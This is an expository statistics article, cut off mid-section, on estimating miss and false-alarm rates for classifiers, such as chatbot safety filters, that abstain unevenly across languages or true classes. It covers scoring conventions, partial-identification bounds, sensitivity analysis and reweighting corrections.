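# Estimating error rates of classifiers that abstain unequally across input sources

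## What an error rate means when a classifier can abstain

An abstaining classifier sometimes gives no answer. A common example is a safety filter, a program (often a language model) that reads chatbot transcripts and labels each one "harmful" or "harmless" so that the operator can block the harmful ones. On some transcripts the filter returns neither label. An evaluator measuring how often the filter is wrong must decide how to count those transcripts, and the error rate means little to readers who don't know what the evaluator decided.

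A *verdict* is a definite answer that someone who knows the truth can score as right or wrong. An *abstention* is any outcome that leaves no usable verdict, whatever caused it.

Abstentions distort error rates most when they fall unevenly. If a filter abstains more often on harmful transcripts than on harmless ones, this distorts its *miss rate* (its error rate on truly harmful inputs) and its *false alarm rate* (its error rate on truly harmless ones). A filter may also abstain more often on inputs from one origin, such as a language, clinic or camera, than on inputs from another. This distorts comparisons between origins and any figure that pools them. *Source* here means the population an input comes from, whether that is a true class or an origin.

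### How a verdict goes missing

Some classifiers compute a confidence score for each answer and abstain when the score is too low. Human experts also abstain, as when a forensic examiner compares two bullets and reports "inconclusive". *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) sorts classifiers' abstentions by cause. In ambiguity rejection, the classifier cannot tell the classes apart in some region, for instance because harmful and harmless inputs there look alike. In novelty rejection, the input is too unlike anything in the training data.

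A classifier can abstain more on some sources than others because their input is less familiar to it. In late 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the documentation for its Azure OpenAI filter, listed eight languages on which the company had trained and tested its text models, and warned that quality might vary in others. A filter that abstained on unfamiliar input would presumably abstain most often in languages missing from such a list.

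Other filters have a third label. Qwen3Guard, a family of openly released safety filters, labels content as "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines content as controversial if its harmfulness may depend on context, or if people running different applications may disagree about whether it is harmful. This isn't quite the same as doubt, since a filter can assign the label with full confidence. But an evaluator whose answer key has only two classes cannot score the label directly. The Qwen Team therefore scores twice, counting "controversial" as "unsafe" in strict mode and as "safe" in loose mode.

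Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, distinguish abstaining from answering "not enough information" in a system that checks scientific claims. "Not enough information" is one of the task's own labels, and the system can withhold any label, including that one, when its confidence is low.

Evaluators often use a language model as a *judge* to grade what other models write, and a judge may also abstain by declining to grade sensitive material. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a paper on a Brazilian-Portuguese language model, describes a test in which the judge, Claude, refused to score two of the six safety items, whatever answer the evaluated model gave.

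A classifier can also produce output that software can't interpret. A filter built on a language model produces text, and a program has to extract the label from it. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, uses regular expressions (searches for fixed patterns of characters) to do this for Qwen3Guard. Text that doesn't fit the pattern yields no label. An evaluation program that only checks whether the extraction worked will count refusals and these formatting failures together. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of how consistently judges decide, records the two separately because they show different things about a judge.

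An input may also never reach the classifier. When Microsoft's filter classes a prompt as harmful, it returns an error message and the model behind it never answers. That error is a verdict if the filter is being evaluated, but an abstention if the classifier being evaluated is a judge that runs behind the filter. The filter can abstain too. Microsoft states that if the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered and the result includes an error message recording this.

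### Coverage, selective error and the price of abstaining

*An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treats the machine reading of worn or noisy print as a problem in statistical decision theory. The designer assigns a weight to each consequence of the machine's decisions, and the best machine minimises the expected weight. Alternatively, the designer fixes the share of characters that the machine may reject and minimises the error rate at that share.

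A common version puts one fixed price on every abstention, an approach that Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, credit to a second paper by Chow, from 1970. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the general formula. If a wrong verdict costs 1, a right one costs nothing and an abstention costs ε, it reduces to

expected cost = P(verdict given, and wrong) + ε × P(abstention).

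The best policy is to give a verdict when the chance of error is below ε and abstain when it is above. With ε = 0.1, for example, the classifier should abstain on every input where its best guess has more than a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. The same ε can therefore produce very different abstention rates across languages if one language has more hard cases than another.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, who name both of Chow's papers among the earliest studies, supplied the formal definitions. They describe an abstaining classifier as a pair of functions. One, f, produces the answer. The other, g, gives the probability that the classifier reveals its answer on a particular input. *Coverage* is the average of g over all inputs, which is to say the share of inputs that receive a verdict. Risk is the average loss on the accepted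 inputs:

$$R(f,g) = \frac{E[\ell(f(X),Y)\, g(X)]}{E[g(X)]}$$

Here X is the input, Y is the true label, and ℓ is the loss. When ℓ is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, this is the *selective error*, the number of wrong verdicts divided by the total number of verdicts.

Neither coverage nor selective error is very informative alone. El-Yaniv and Wiener note that a classifier can trivially reach zero risk by rejecting every input. The same problem arises in any scheme that doesn't penalize abstention. Abdaljalil and colleagues set the abstention penalty to zero in their system, reasoning that in science a wrong conclusion does more harm than none, so they need a separate constraint on coverage to prevent the system from always abstaining.

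### Six counts and four scoring conventions

Each input has one of two true labels and the filter gives one of three outcomes, so an evaluator needs only six counts for a single source of traffic.

| | Verdict "harmful" | Abstention | Verdict "harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | a | b | c |
| Truly harmless | d | e | f |

In *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, Luby and Kadane (2025) take a table of this form from a 2020 paper by Hofmann and colleagues and list four ways to calculate error rates from it. Each is a *scoring convention*, a rule for counting abstentions.

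| Abstentions count as | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (left out) | c / (a + c) | d / (d + f) |
| Correct | c / (a + b + c) | d / (d + e + f) |
| Half wrong | (c + b/2) / (a + b + c) | (d + e/2) / (d + e + f) |
| Wrong | (c + b) / (a + b + c) | (d + e) / (d + e + f) |

Leaving abstentions out gives the selective error within each true class. Counting them as correct gives the *per-input error*, which is the number of wrong verdicts divided by the number of all inputs, including abstentions. Forensic scientists have often counted abstentions as correct in their published error rates, and have argued for years about whether they should.

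In the formulas, the miss rate depends on b and the false alarm rate on e, and in practice b and e can differ greatly. Luby and Kadane tabulate two large studies of examiners. In the fingerprint study, examiners reached no conclusion on 63% of the pairs from the same finger and 29% of the pairs from different fingers. In the bullet study, examiners reached no conclusion on 22% of bullets from the same gun and 66% of bullets from different guns. Because of this imbalance between true classes, counting abstentions as wrong (or as correct) would change the two error rates in either study by very different amounts.

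Excluding abstentions does not solve the problem, because abstention removes different fractions of the samples used to calculate the two rates. As an extreme case, suppose a filter either returns "harmful" or abstains. Its selective miss rate is 0%, and its selective false alarm rate is 100% because every verdict it gives on a harmless transcript is a false alarm. Both rates stay the same whether it flags one harmless transcript in a million or half of them.

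### Two languages

Suppose a filter screens 1,000 harmful transcripts in each of two languages. In language A, it abstains on 50 and wrongly passes 95. In language B, it abstains on 600 and wrongly passes 32.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful transcripts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 855 | 368 |
| Abstentions | 50 | 600 |
| Missed | 95 | 32 |
| Miss rate, abstentions left out | 10.0% | 8.0% |
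| Miss rate, abstentions correct | 9.5% | 3.2% |
| Miss rate, abstentions half wrong | 12.0% | 33.2% |
| Miss rate, abstentions wrong | 14.5% | 63.2% |

The filter does better in language B than in language A under the first two conventions, but much worse under the other two. The counts are the same under all four, so the reversal comes entirely from how the conventions treat the 650 abstentions, 600 of which are in B. The error rate for A ranges from 9.5% to 14.5%, which is narrow enough for most purposes, but the rate for B ranges from 3.2% to 63.2%.

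Pooling adds a further problem, because the pooled selective error can change with the mix of languages even when the filter behaves the same in each. With equal numbers of harmful transcripts in the two languages, the pooled selective error is 127 misses out of 1,350 verdicts, or 9.4%, and 32.5% of the transcripts get no verdict. If the mix shifts to 20% A and 80% B, then out of every 1,000 harmful transcripts, 200 are in A, where the filter gives 190 verdicts and misses 19. The other 800 are in B, where it gives 320 verdicts and misses 25.6 on average. The pooled selective error falls to 44.6 out of 510, or 8.7%, while the share without a verdict rises to 49%.

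An operator who tracked only the pooled selective error would see an improvement, because pooling weights each language by its number of verdicts, and the share from language B, which has the lower selective error, has risen from 30% to 63%. But if transcripts without a verdict pass through unblocked, the share of harmful transcripts that get past the filter has risen from 38.9% to 53.5%.

### Which question each error rate answers

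Selective error is for someone who has a verdict in hand. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, give the example of a patient whose diagnosis a system has accepted as confident enough, and who wants to know the risk that it is wrong. (The overall selective error answers that. The miss rate starts from the truth and not from the verdict, so a moderator looking at a "harmless" label needs the share of such labels that are false, c / (c + f), which also depends on how common harmful transcripts are.)

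Per-input error is the probability that an input will get a wrong verdict, calculated before anyone knows which inputs will get one. Traub and colleagues call it generalized risk and describe it as the probability of a silent failure, meaning a wrong answer that the system lets through. It equals selective error times coverage, so language B's low coverage brings its rate down to 8.0% × 40% = 3.2%. Traub and colleagues argue that per-input error is better for comparing methods across many abstention thresholds, because selective error presupposes that the selection has already happened. When they replaced the usual summary measure with one built on per-input error, the rankings of methods changed substantially on five of six data sets. Their argument is reasonable for benchmarking, where coverage varies over its full range, but it is a poor argument for quoting 3.2% on its own at one fixed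 threshold, since a filter that abstained on everything would score 0%.

*Forced-choice error* is the error rate the classifier would have had if it had been made to give a verdict on every input. Choe and colleagues, who call the corresponding measure the counterfactual score, illustrate it with an image-recognition service whose free version abstains and whose paid version always answers. A customer who has tried only the free version wants to know how good the paid one is. The formula is simple:

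forced-choice error = per-input error + (share of abstentions × error rate of the withheld verdicts).

The customer never observes the last factor, the error rate on withheld verdicts. Assuming that all withheld verdicts are right, and then that all are wrong, gives worst-case bounds. For the miss rate in language B, these are the 3.2% and 63.2% in the table. If the withheld verdicts would have been wrong equally often in both languages, language B has the higher forced-choice miss rate once that shared rate exceeds about 11.5%, which is only slightly above the filter's 10.0% miss rate on revealed verdicts in language A.

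The selective error can be lower or higher than the forced-choice error, depending on which verdicts are withheld. If a filter abstains when its confidence is low, and its confidence scores help predict its errors, the withheld verdicts will be worse than average and the selective error will understate the forced-choice error. But a judge that declines to grade the most lurid transcripts may be withholding verdicts that would have been easy to get right. For example, if only 2% of the 600 withheld verdicts in language B would have been wrong, the forced-choice miss rate there is 4.4%, well below the selective figure of 8.0%.

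None of these three rates settles what happens to a harmful transcript in deployment, because something always happens to the inputs on which the filter abstains. A person reviews them, or a slower model does, or a default rule applies. The error of the whole system is

system error = per-input error + (share of abstentions × error rate of the fallback on them).

This has the same form as Chow's expected cost, with the fallback's error rate replacing ε. When a filter is down or too slow, Microsoft's default is to let the request through. For harmful transcripts, this is equivalent to counting abstentions as wrong, and the system's miss rates would be 14.5% and 63.2%. Blocking by default would give 9.5% and 3.2%. For harmless transcripts, letting the request through is correct and blocking it is a false alarm, so neither default corresponds to a single scoring convention across both true classes.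 Counting abstentions as correct in both classes describes a system whose fallback never errs, and counting them as half wrong describes one whose fallback decides by coin toss.

Human review falls in between. If reviewers miss 10% of the harmful transcripts passed to them, the system's miss rate is 10.0% in language A and 9.2% in B. If they miss 20%, the rates are 10.5% and 15.2%, so B now has the higher rate. System error is usually the most relevant number for an operator with a settled fallback. Calculating it requires measuring the fallback on the inputs that reach it, and those inputs may well be harder than average.

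### Three ways for verdicts to be missing

How much we can infer about the withheld verdicts from the revealed ones depends on why the withheld ones are missing. Choe and colleagues treat abstentions as missing data, using a framework that the statistician Donald Rubin published in 1976. School exams provide an everyday example of each type of missing data in that framework.

Verdicts are *missing completely at random* when the abstentions are a uniformly random subset of all inputs. If a teacher spills coffee on a few papers from a well-shuffled pile, the average mark on the legible papers is still a fair estimate of the average for everyone. A random server fault might make a filter abstain in this way, and then selective error and forced-choice error agree apart from sampling noise. If this were true in language B, 8.0% would be the right estimate for all 1,000 transcripts.

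The next case is called *missing at random*, a name that misleads most people. It means that among inputs with the same recorded characteristics, abstention is unrelated to whether the verdict would have been wrong. Abstention rates can still differ by any amount between inputs whose recorded characteristics differ. Suppose a courier loses a third of the exam papers from one remote school and none from the others. The plain average mark over the surviving papers then gives that school too little weight. But the examiners know which school each paper came from, and within the remote school the loss was unrelated to the marks, so they can correct the average by counting that school's surviving papers more heavily. Weighting corrections of this kind rely on the missing-at-random condition.

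Verdicts are *not missing at random* when, even after the evaluator has accounted for everything on record, abstention still depends on whether the verdict would have been wrong. A school has the same problem if pupils who expect to fail don't hand in their papers and nothing in its register distinguishes them from the others. The average mark on the submitted papers is then too high for the class as a whole, and the school can't tell from those papers by how much.

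Whether verdicts are missing at random depends on the evaluator's records as well as on the classifier. Choe and colleagues prove that if the test data is independent of the training data, scores are missing at random given the input, because the classifier abstains without access to the true label. But the proof conditions on the entire input, including the full transcript, and an evaluator who has kept only the language and the outcome cannot do that. Within language B, a filter that abstains when unsure withholds mostly the verdicts that are more likely to be wrong, so given only that evaluator's records, the verdicts are not missing at random.

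The same point applies to a finding in *JudgeSense*. On a task built from medical texts, one judge declined a quarter of the items and another, given identical prompts, declined none. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe the lost verdicts as not missing at random. They are surely right that the losses concentrate on sensitive topics, but that is not enough to meet the strict definition. If the topic alone triggers the refusals and the evaluator has recorded the topic, the verdicts are missing at random within each topic. For the verdicts to be not missing at random, the judge must decline more often, among items on the same topic, where it would have been wrong (or right). The six counts cannot distinguish these possibilities, because that would require the withheld verdicts.

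## Theory: what the data show without assumptions

When a classifier abstains on some inputs, anywhere from none to all of its withheld verdicts would have been wrong. These two extremes give lower and upper bounds on its forced-choice error rate without assuming anything about why it abstained.

### Deriving the bounds

Economists developed the method for problems like income surveys, in which some people decline to answer. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of the field, traces it to work that the economist Charles Manski began publishing in 1989. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, starts from the law of total probability. For a classifier, this law yields the earlier formula for forced-choice error: per-input error plus the abstention rate times the error rate of the withheld verdicts. An evaluator with an answer key can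 estimate everything in it except that last error rate, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Setting it to 0 and then to 1 gives

per-input error ≤ forced-choice error ≤ per-input error + abstention rate.

The distance between these worst-case bounds is exactly the abstention rate. Without further information, no narrower bounds are valid. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, derive the same kind of interval for the average customer rating when many customers never submit one, and show that any other valid interval must contain it. This is because some way of filling in the missing answers produces each value inside the interval.

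Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't narrow the gap between the bounds. Manski distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as the sample grows, from the problem of identification, which remains even with unlimited data. If a filter abstains on 60% of harmful transcripts, it will also abstain on about 60% of the next million, so the evaluator can estimate each bound very precisely but the two will stay about 60 points apart.

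### Comparing the two languages

In the two-language example, the forced-choice miss rate lies between 9.5% and 14.5% in A and between 3.2% and 63.2% in B. These bounds are the lowest and highest rates in the earlier table.

The difference, B minus A, is lowest when B is at its best case and A at its worst, 3.2 − 14.5 = −11.3 points. It is highest in the reverse case, 63.2 − 9.5 = +53.7 points. Manski warns that subtracting bounds like this generally gives too wide a range. That happens when both quantities depend on the same missing data, because one quantity's maximum may then rule out the other's minimum. Here the withheld verdicts in A and B are separate, so both extremes are possible and the range is as tight as the data allow.

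The range includes zero, so the data alone cannot show in which language the filter performs better. With 32 misses, language B's worst case would beat language A's best case only if B had fewer than 63 abstentions per 1,000.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

Any stronger conclusion requires an assumption about the withheld verdicts. Stronger assumptions make the inference less credible, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

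One fairly weak assumption is that the filter would have been wrong at least as often on the inputs where it abstained as on those where it gave a verdict. Selective error then replaces per-input error as the lower bound. The range becomes 10.0% to 14.5% in A and 8.0% to 63.2% in B, and the difference (B minus A) lies between −6.5 and +53.2 points. The assumption rules out some of the lowest error rates for B, but B's error rate could still be either lower or higher than A's.

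The assumption is natural for a classifier that abstains when its confidence is low, but even then it may add little, because the withheld verdicts can be about as accurate as the rest. Choe and colleagues simulated two classifiers that each abstained near their own decision boundary, where they switch from one answer to the other. Classifier B's error rate was 19% on the verdicts it gave and 26% overall, so its withheld verdicts were wrong much more often. Classifier A's error rate was 14% on both measures. The simulation had flipped 15% of the true labels at random, which accounts for essentially all of A's errors, and the flipped labels were no more common near the boundary than elsewhere.

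When abstention follows a topic or a policy, the assumption can fail outright. Luby and Kadane describe an FBI policy that bars examiners from excluding a gun as the source of a bullet based on individual marks unless they have a physical firearm of the same make and model. Without one, an examiner following the policy will report "inconclusive" even when the marks plainly differ. The judge that declines lurid transcripts even when they are easy to judge is another example.

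If the withheld verdicts would be wrong no more often than the given ones, selective error becomes the upper bound. The ranges are then 9.5% to 10.0% in A and 3.2% to 8.0% in B, so B has the lower miss rate. An evaluator can therefore rank the languages by assuming that the filter abstains mostly on easy transcripts, but not by assuming the opposite.

The test data cannot show which of them is right. Manski points out that data cannot refute an assumption about the missing outcomes alone, though they can sometimes refute one about the whole population. If a vendor claimed that the forced-choice miss rate in language B was 2%, the 32 observed misses would be enough to disprove it (sampling error aside). The data could not disprove a vendor's claim that the withheld verdicts were easy.

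A second measurement can narrow the range much further. Chen and colleagues use a language model to estimate each customer's satisfaction from customer-service chats. They assume that, among customers who would give the same rating and have the same recorded characteristics, these estimates are unrelated to whether the customer submitted a rating. The estimates don't have to be accurate. In semi-synthetic experiments built on real dialogues, their intervals were about 89% narrower than those without the extra measure.

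For the filter in language B, a second filter could supply the extra measure. Suppose it passes half of the harmful transcripts that the original filter missed, a tenth of those that the original flagged, and 18% of the 600 on which the original abstained. Under the analogous assumption, a share q of the 600 resembles the missed transcripts and the rest resemble the flagged ones. Then 0.5q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.18, so q is 20% and the forced-choice miss rate is 3.2% + 60% × 20% = 15.2%. This is a single value, whereas ratings with several levels usually leave a range. But the assumption fails if the same transcripts are hard for both filters, which seems quite likely if the filters were trained on similar data. The second filter may then pass many of the 600 regardless of what the original would have answered.

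### Sensitivity analysis and tipping points

An evaluator can treat the error rate on withheld verdicts as an unknown and report the result for each possible value, rather than defend one assumption about it. In language B, the forced-choice miss rate is 3.2% plus 60% of that unknown rate.

| Assumed error rate on B's withheld verdicts | Forced-choice miss rate in B | Matching scoring convention |
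|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.2% | Abstentions correct |
| 8% | 8.0% | Abstentions left out |
| 11.3% | 10.0% | |
| 20% | 15.2% | |
| 50% | 33.2% | Abstentions half wrong |
| 100% | 63.2% | Abstentions wrong |

Using any scoring convention to estimate forced-choice error means guessing the unknown error rate on the inputs where the classifier abstained. Even leaving abstentions out gives the same estimate as assuming that the classifier would have been wrong on those inputs exactly as often as on the ones it answered.

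A *tipping point* is the value at which a conclusion changes, here the miss rate on B's withheld transcripts above which B is worse than A. If A's forced-choice miss rate is 10%, B is worse when the filter would have missed more than 68 of B's 600 withheld transcripts, so the tipping point is 11.3%. As A's rate varies within its bounds, the tipping point ranges from 10.5% to 18.8%. Whatever A's rate is within those bounds, B is better if the miss rate on its withheld transcripts is below 10.5% and worse if it is above 18.8%.

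This question is much easier than the original one, because the evaluator only has to judge whether the unknown rate falls above or below a fairly narrow band. The filter missed 8.0% of the B transcripts on which it gave a verdict, so a rate of 11.3% means that the verdicts it withheld are 1.4 times as error-prone as those it gave. That is a small gap for a filter that abstains when unsure, so B is probably the worse language despite its lower selective error. If the filter instead abstains whenever a certain topic comes up, we have no particular reason to expect even that gap.

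Kline and Santos (2013), in *Sensitivity to missing data assumptions*, use a different parameter, which measures how far the data depart from missing at random. In one of their interpretations, a share k of the missing cases can be anything, while the rest resemble the observed cases with the same recorded characteristics. At k = 0 the data are missing at random, and k = 1 gives the worst-case bounds. Applied to the filter, with language as the only recorded characteristic, this puts the error rate between 8.0 − 4.8k and 8.0 + 55.2k per cent in B and between 10.0 − 0.5k and 10.0 + 4.5k per cent in A. At k = 0, B is better by two points. The ranges start to overlap at k ≈ 0.036, so about 22 unrepresentative transcripts among B's 600 missing transcripts (and two among A's 50) could erase B's advantage.

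There is good reason to expect k to be above zero. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), which concerns algorithms whose outcomes are only partly observed, warns that the missing-at-random assumption may fail when cases are selected using unrecorded "soft information" such as interviews or free text. An evaluator who has logged only the language has the same problem.

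Kline and Santos measured the departure from missing at random in one case, a 1973 US survey of workers for which tax records were also available. Within demographic groups, people with very high and very low earnings were the most likely to lack valid survey answers, so earnings were not missing at random given demographics. The size of the departure varied substantially between groups. They also analyzed census data in which about a quarter of weekly earnings were missing. The finding that schooling paid off more in 1990 than in 1980 held up fairly well except among the lowest earners, but findings about changes in the 1990s were very sensitive to small departures.

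Tipping points also work for labels that are present but wrong. *RAW* (2026) estimates how a chatbot's refusals affect whether users re-engage, using a language-model judge to decide which replies count as refusals. One of its checks calculates how many conversations labelled as compliant would have to be refusals for an apparent negative effect to disappear. Suppose, for illustration, that 50% of users re-engage after a refusal and 60% would have otherwise. In the worst case, where every user in a mislabelled conversation re-engages, the answer is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 20%.

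### Adding sampling error

The bounds so far are calculated as if the observed counts were exact, but another 1,000 transcripts would give slightly different counts. A confidence interval has to extend beyond the estimated bounds to allow for this variation.

How far it should extend depends on what it is meant to contain. Joel Horowitz and Manski had built intervals that contain the entire range between the bounds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, argue that researchers may instead want an interval that contains the true value with that probability, and this interval can be shorter. When the bounds are far apart, the true value can be close to only one of them, so the interval can realistically miss it on only one side. The researcher can assign the full 5% risk to that side. This means going 1.645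 standard errors beyond the bound, where an ordinary two-sided interval would go 1.96. Since nobody knows which bound is the close one, the researcher does this at both ends:

$$[\,L - C\,s_L,\;\; U + C\,s_U\,]$$

Here L and U are the estimated bounds, s_L and s_U are their standard errors, and C is 1.645. With 1,000 harmful transcripts in each language, the interval is 8.0% to 16.3% in A and 2.3% to 65.7% in B. Sampling error adds a little over three points to the width of each interval, which matters in A but hardly at all in B. With 100,000 transcripts, the interval for B would still be 3.1% to 63.5%.

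Using 1.645 everywhere causes trouble when abstentions are rare. The bounds then nearly coincide, the interval can miss on either side, and the real confidence level can drop towards 90%. A classifier with a handful of abstentions could even get a *shorter* interval than one with none, which makes no sense. Imbens and Manski fix this by choosing C to satisfy

$$\Phi\!\left(C + \frac{U-L}{\max(s_L, s_U)}\right) - \Phi(-C) = 0.95,$$

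where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. C then rises smoothly from 1.645 to 1.96 as the gap between the bounds closes. In both of the example languages the gap is wide enough that C stays at 1.645.

### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Many researchers consider worst-case bounds too wide to be useful. Dervovic and Cashmore (2025), in *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, study the reverse problem, in which the classifier answers every input but some of the true labels are missing. They computed best and worst cases for accuracy and several other measures with 10%, 20% and 30% of labels missing. For accuracy, the gap between the two is again the share that is missing. They judged the results "clearly too loose to be of use to a practitioner" and instead use multiple imputation, which fills in each missing label at random according to an estimated probability,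 repeats this many times, and reports the distribution of the resulting scores.

In their experiments, this distribution was generally in the right place, even when labels were not missing at random. That is encouraging, but they could check this only because they had the true labels. The method's precision comes from the estimated probabilities, which they estimate without any special allowance for labels that are not missing at random. *Inference with Imputed Data*, a paper on filling in missing values, concludes that no specific set of assumptions can be a realistic general solution. The same caution applies to corrections that assume labels are missing at random, such as Choe and colleagues' doubly robust estimator.

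Kline and Santos object that worst-case bounds allow for patterns of missing data that most researchers would find implausible. This is a fair description of the upper bound in language B. To reach 63.2%, the filter would have to miss all 600 withheld transcripts after missing only 8% of the others, while a coin toss would miss only about half of the 600. However, it isn't safe to lower the bound to 33.2% by assuming that the filter's miss rate on the withheld transcripts is no worse than a coin toss's. A filter that leans towards "harmless" whenever it doesn't understand a transcript could miss nearly all the harmful ones in an unfamiliar language while doing very well on the harmless ones.

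The bounds are still worth reporting because doing so is honest and because people who disagree about why a filter abstains can agree on them. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions "incredible certitude" and argues that scientists who want people to trust what they know should also state what they don't. US regulators' guidance on diagnostic tests similarly amounts to reporting a best and a worst case for inconclusive results.

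How valid the complaint is depends on the abstention rate. The bounds for language A are five points apart, which is narrow enough to be useful. The bounds for B are nearly useless for choosing between filters because the evaluator has seen only 400 of 1,000 verdicts. Quoting 8.0% as the forced-choice rate would hide this problem without fixing it. An evaluator can do better than the bounds by defending a stronger assumption or, preferably, by obtaining some of the missing verdicts. If the vendor could force the filter to answer on a random 100 of the 600 transcripts it abstained on, and it missed 20, the forced-choice miss rate in B would be about 15%, give or take five points. Those 100 verdicts would narrow the range for B more than a million additional transcripts with the usual abstentions.

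### When the question is selective error

None of this applies to the selective error, because every verdict that enters it is visible. Even if all 600 withheld verdicts in language B would have been wrong, the filter's miss rate on the other 400 harmful transcripts would still be 8.0%. The only uncertainty is sampling error, which shrinks with more data. An ordinary 95% interval runs from about 5.3% to 10.7% in B and from 8.1% to 11.9% in A, so 1,000 transcripts per language are too few to establish that the two-point difference between the languages is real. The withheld verdicts matter again if the operator changes the filter to abstain less often, because some of those transcripts would then receive verdicts.

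## Theory: corrections that treat abstentions as missing predictions

The worst-case bounds on language B's forced-choice miss rate are 60 percentage points apart. Choe and colleagues give conditions under which an evaluator can replace such a range with a single estimate and an ordinary confidence interval. These conditions are hard to meet, and a filter that abstains at a fixed confidence threshold violates one of them outright. Still, an evaluator can use them to work out what data to record, or request from a vendor, to narrow the range.

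### The target and its two conditions

In their model, a classifier forms a prediction f(X) on an input X and then abstains with probability π(X). R is 1 if it abstains and 0 if it gives a verdict. S is the score that the prediction earns against the true label, whether or not anyone sees the prediction. The evaluator sees X and R for every input, but S only where R = 0. The target, which they call the counterfactual score, is

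$$\psi = E[S],$$

the average score if the classifier had to answer every time. When S is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, forced-choice error is 1 − ψ. Other scoring rules work too, such as the Brier score, which also penalizes misplaced confidence. The evaluator doesn't need to know f or π, which suits someone testing a vendor's product from outside.

The first condition is that scores are missing at random given X, written S ⫫ R | X. The second is *positivity*, which requires some ε > 0 such that π(X) ≤ 1 − ε for every input, so that each input has a probability of at least ε of receiving a verdict.

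Given both conditions, the argument is short. Let μ₀(x) be the average score of the revealed predictions on inputs of kind x. Positivity ensures that there are revealed predictions for every x, so μ₀ exists everywhere. Because scores are missing at random, the hidden predictions at x have the same average as the revealed ones. Averaging over all inputs then gives

$$E[\mu_0(X)] = E\big[E[S \mid R=0, X]\big] = E\big[E[S \mid X]\big] = \psi.$$

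If either condition fails, more data won't help estimate ψ. For example, two filters might always abstain on transcripts above a certain length and give identical verdicts on the rest, though one would have been right on every long transcript and the other wrong on all of them. Their values of ψ differ, but any data an evaluator could collect would look the same for both. The same problem can arise when positivity holds if, among transcripts that look alike in the evaluator's records, a filter abstains mainly on those it would have misclassified.

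### Reweighting language B

Suppose the evaluator recorded the length of each harmful transcript in language B.

| | Short | Long | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful transcripts | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Verdicts | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Missed | 15 | 17 | 32 |
| Miss rate among verdicts | 5.0% | 17.0% | 8.0% |
| Share receiving a verdict | 60% | 20% | 40% |

Short transcripts are half of the traffic but supply three quarters of the verdicts, so the selective error of 8.0% gives too much weight to the length with the lower miss rate. The simplest correction, stratification, averages the miss rates for short and long transcripts in proportion to traffic, which gives 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 17% = 11.0%. This is right if, among transcripts of the same length, abstention is unrelated to whether the filter would have missed.

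If language A's 50 abstentions fall at random, its forced-choice miss rate equals its selective rate of 10.0%, and B becomes the worse language. The correction implies that the filter would have missed 10 of the 200 withheld short transcripts and 68 of the 400 long ones, or 13% of the 600, which is above the 11.3% tipping point.

The corrected estimate is noisier because it depends heavily on the 17 misses among long transcripts, which now count as 85. Its 95% interval runs from about 7.1% to 14.9% around 11.0%, whereas the interval for the selective error ran from 5.3% to 10.7%. The one-point gap between the languages is therefore well within sampling error. The correction removes B's apparent advantage, but 1,000 transcripts per language are too few to establish that B is worse.

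Two other methods also give 11.0%. One is to predict the missing scores. The evaluator fits a model of μ₀, here just 5% for short transcripts and 17% for long ones, and averages the model's predictions over all 1,000 transcripts. Statisticians call this the plug-in estimator.

The other is *inverse probability weighting*, which weights each verdict by one divided by its chance of being revealed. A verdict on a short transcript counts as 1/0.6, or 1.67 transcripts, and a verdict on a long one counts as 1/0.2, or 5. The 32 misses, 15 on short transcripts and 17 on long ones, then represent 15 × 1.67 + 17 × 5 = 110 misses per 1,000.

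With two strata, all three methods reduce to the same calculation. They differ when the evaluator has recorded dozens of characteristics and needs a statistical model to relate them to scores or abstentions. The plug-in estimator then depends entirely on the model of scores, and Choe and colleagues warn that it can be badly biased. Inverse weighting depends entirely on the model of abstentions, and it gives wide intervals because it ignores whatever is predictable about the scores.

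None of the methods works if no long transcript gets a verdict. The weight for a long transcript would be one divided by zero. Fitting a smooth curve of miss rate against length would still produce an estimate, but only by extending the curve to lengths with no verdicts. Even if verdicts are missing at random among the short transcripts, the miss rate for long transcripts could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall miss rate could be anywhere from 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 0% = 2.5% to 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 100% = 52.5%.

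Having verdicts on only a few long transcripts is hardly better. If two received verdicts, each would count as 250 transcripts, and the estimate would be 2.5%, 27.5% or 52.5% depending on whether the filter missed neither, one or both.

### The doubly robust estimator

Choe and colleagues recommend combining the model of scores with the model of abstentions. For n inputs, their estimator is

$$\hat\psi_{dr} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[\hat m_i + w_i\,(S_i - \hat m_i)\big], \qquad \hat m_i = \hat\mu_0(X_i), \quad w_i = \frac{1-R_i}{1-\hat\pi(X_i)}.$$

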